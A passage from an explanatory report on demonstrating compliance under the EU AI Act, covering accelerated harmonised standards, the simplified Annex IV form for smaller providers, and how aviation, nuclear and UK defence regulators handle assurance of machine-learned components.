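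To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that some drafts could skip the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. National members still comment on each draft, but if they approve it and the draft skips the final vote, the committee deals with their comments in the next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity from a standard with weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

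None of these standards is known to require an assurance argument. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. It supports compliance with Article 17, so it doesn't address whether a detection rate of 98% is enough. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that develops standards, says that prEN 18285 will set out the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. That would help an assessor notice missing evidence. But like the verification activities that Buscemi and colleagues attached to each obligation, it links requirements to evidence without necessarily explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

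Standards will probably shorten the tunnel argument, but the provider would still have to defend goal A. The same AI Act standards have to cover hospitals, employers and motorways, so a standard on accuracy may specify how to choose and test a metric but can hardly set how many missed stopped vehicles are acceptable in a particular tunnel.

The 2026 amendment repeats another shortcut, this one for cybersecurity, from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. If the detector qualifies, its provider could support most of goal F with a declaration it needs anyway.

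### The form for smaller firms

Many providers will be small enough to give the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. According to Steptoe, the upper limit, which applies to small mid-caps, is fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A company making tunnel detectors could easily qualify.

Anyone who takes the simplified route must use the Commission's form. The Commission had not yet established that form when the amendment took effect in July 2026, and the amended article sets no deadline for doing so. A small provider cannot take this route until the form exists, so it should not plan its file around the form's headings before the Commission publishes them.

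Article 11 does not prevent a provider from attaching an argument. The simplification concerns how the provider presents the elements of Annex IV, and the duty to demonstrate compliance applies to companies of every size. If the form has numbered fields, an attached argument could cite them as it would cite documents in a full file. The Commission could settle any doubt by including a space for attachments on the form.

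Notified bodies must accept the form, but they need not accept what the provider writes in it. They can still ask for more evidence or run their own tests under Annex VII. The rule makes no difference for the detector and most other Annex III systems, since no notified body is involved.

The form could still influence small companies more than any guidance about safety cases. A busy engineer will treat its fields as the whole task, and if every field requires only a description, the company will produce an inventory. Adding the question "Why is this evidence enough for the system's intended use?" under each requirement would get at least a rough argument from thousands of firms that will never learn GSN. Some firms would copy their answers from a language model, but an authority could compare those answers with the test reports.

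### AI in aviation, nuclear power and defence

The sectors that supplied the two models for an Annex IV file now have to deal with machine-learned components themselves, and so far each is mostly extending its old approach.

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It follows the aviation tradition of giving applicants objectives and acceptable ways to meet them, and does not make a safety case the organising document. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this material to particular parts of aviation.

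The AI Act affects these rules only indirectly, through the Commission's duty to take the high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendment added that duty to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Aviation keeps its own authorities and assessment procedures, so a maker of AI for aircraft, unlike the maker of the tunnel detector, will deal with an expert regulator before release.

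ONR can regulate AI through existing duties, because the requirement for an adequate safety case also covers a neural network that helps control or inspect a reactor. In September 2024 ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear applications. It offers principles and creates no new licensing requirements. The regulators want developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A tool that suggests which welds to inspect first therefore needs less justification than one that acts on the plant by itself.

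The UK Ministry of Defence issued its main rules on AI, a directive on dependable AI called JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. It adds to the ministry's existing safety rules, so a contractor whose equipment contains a learned component still needs a safety case where Defence Standard 00-56 applies. The Duty Holder reads the contractor's argument and can reject it.
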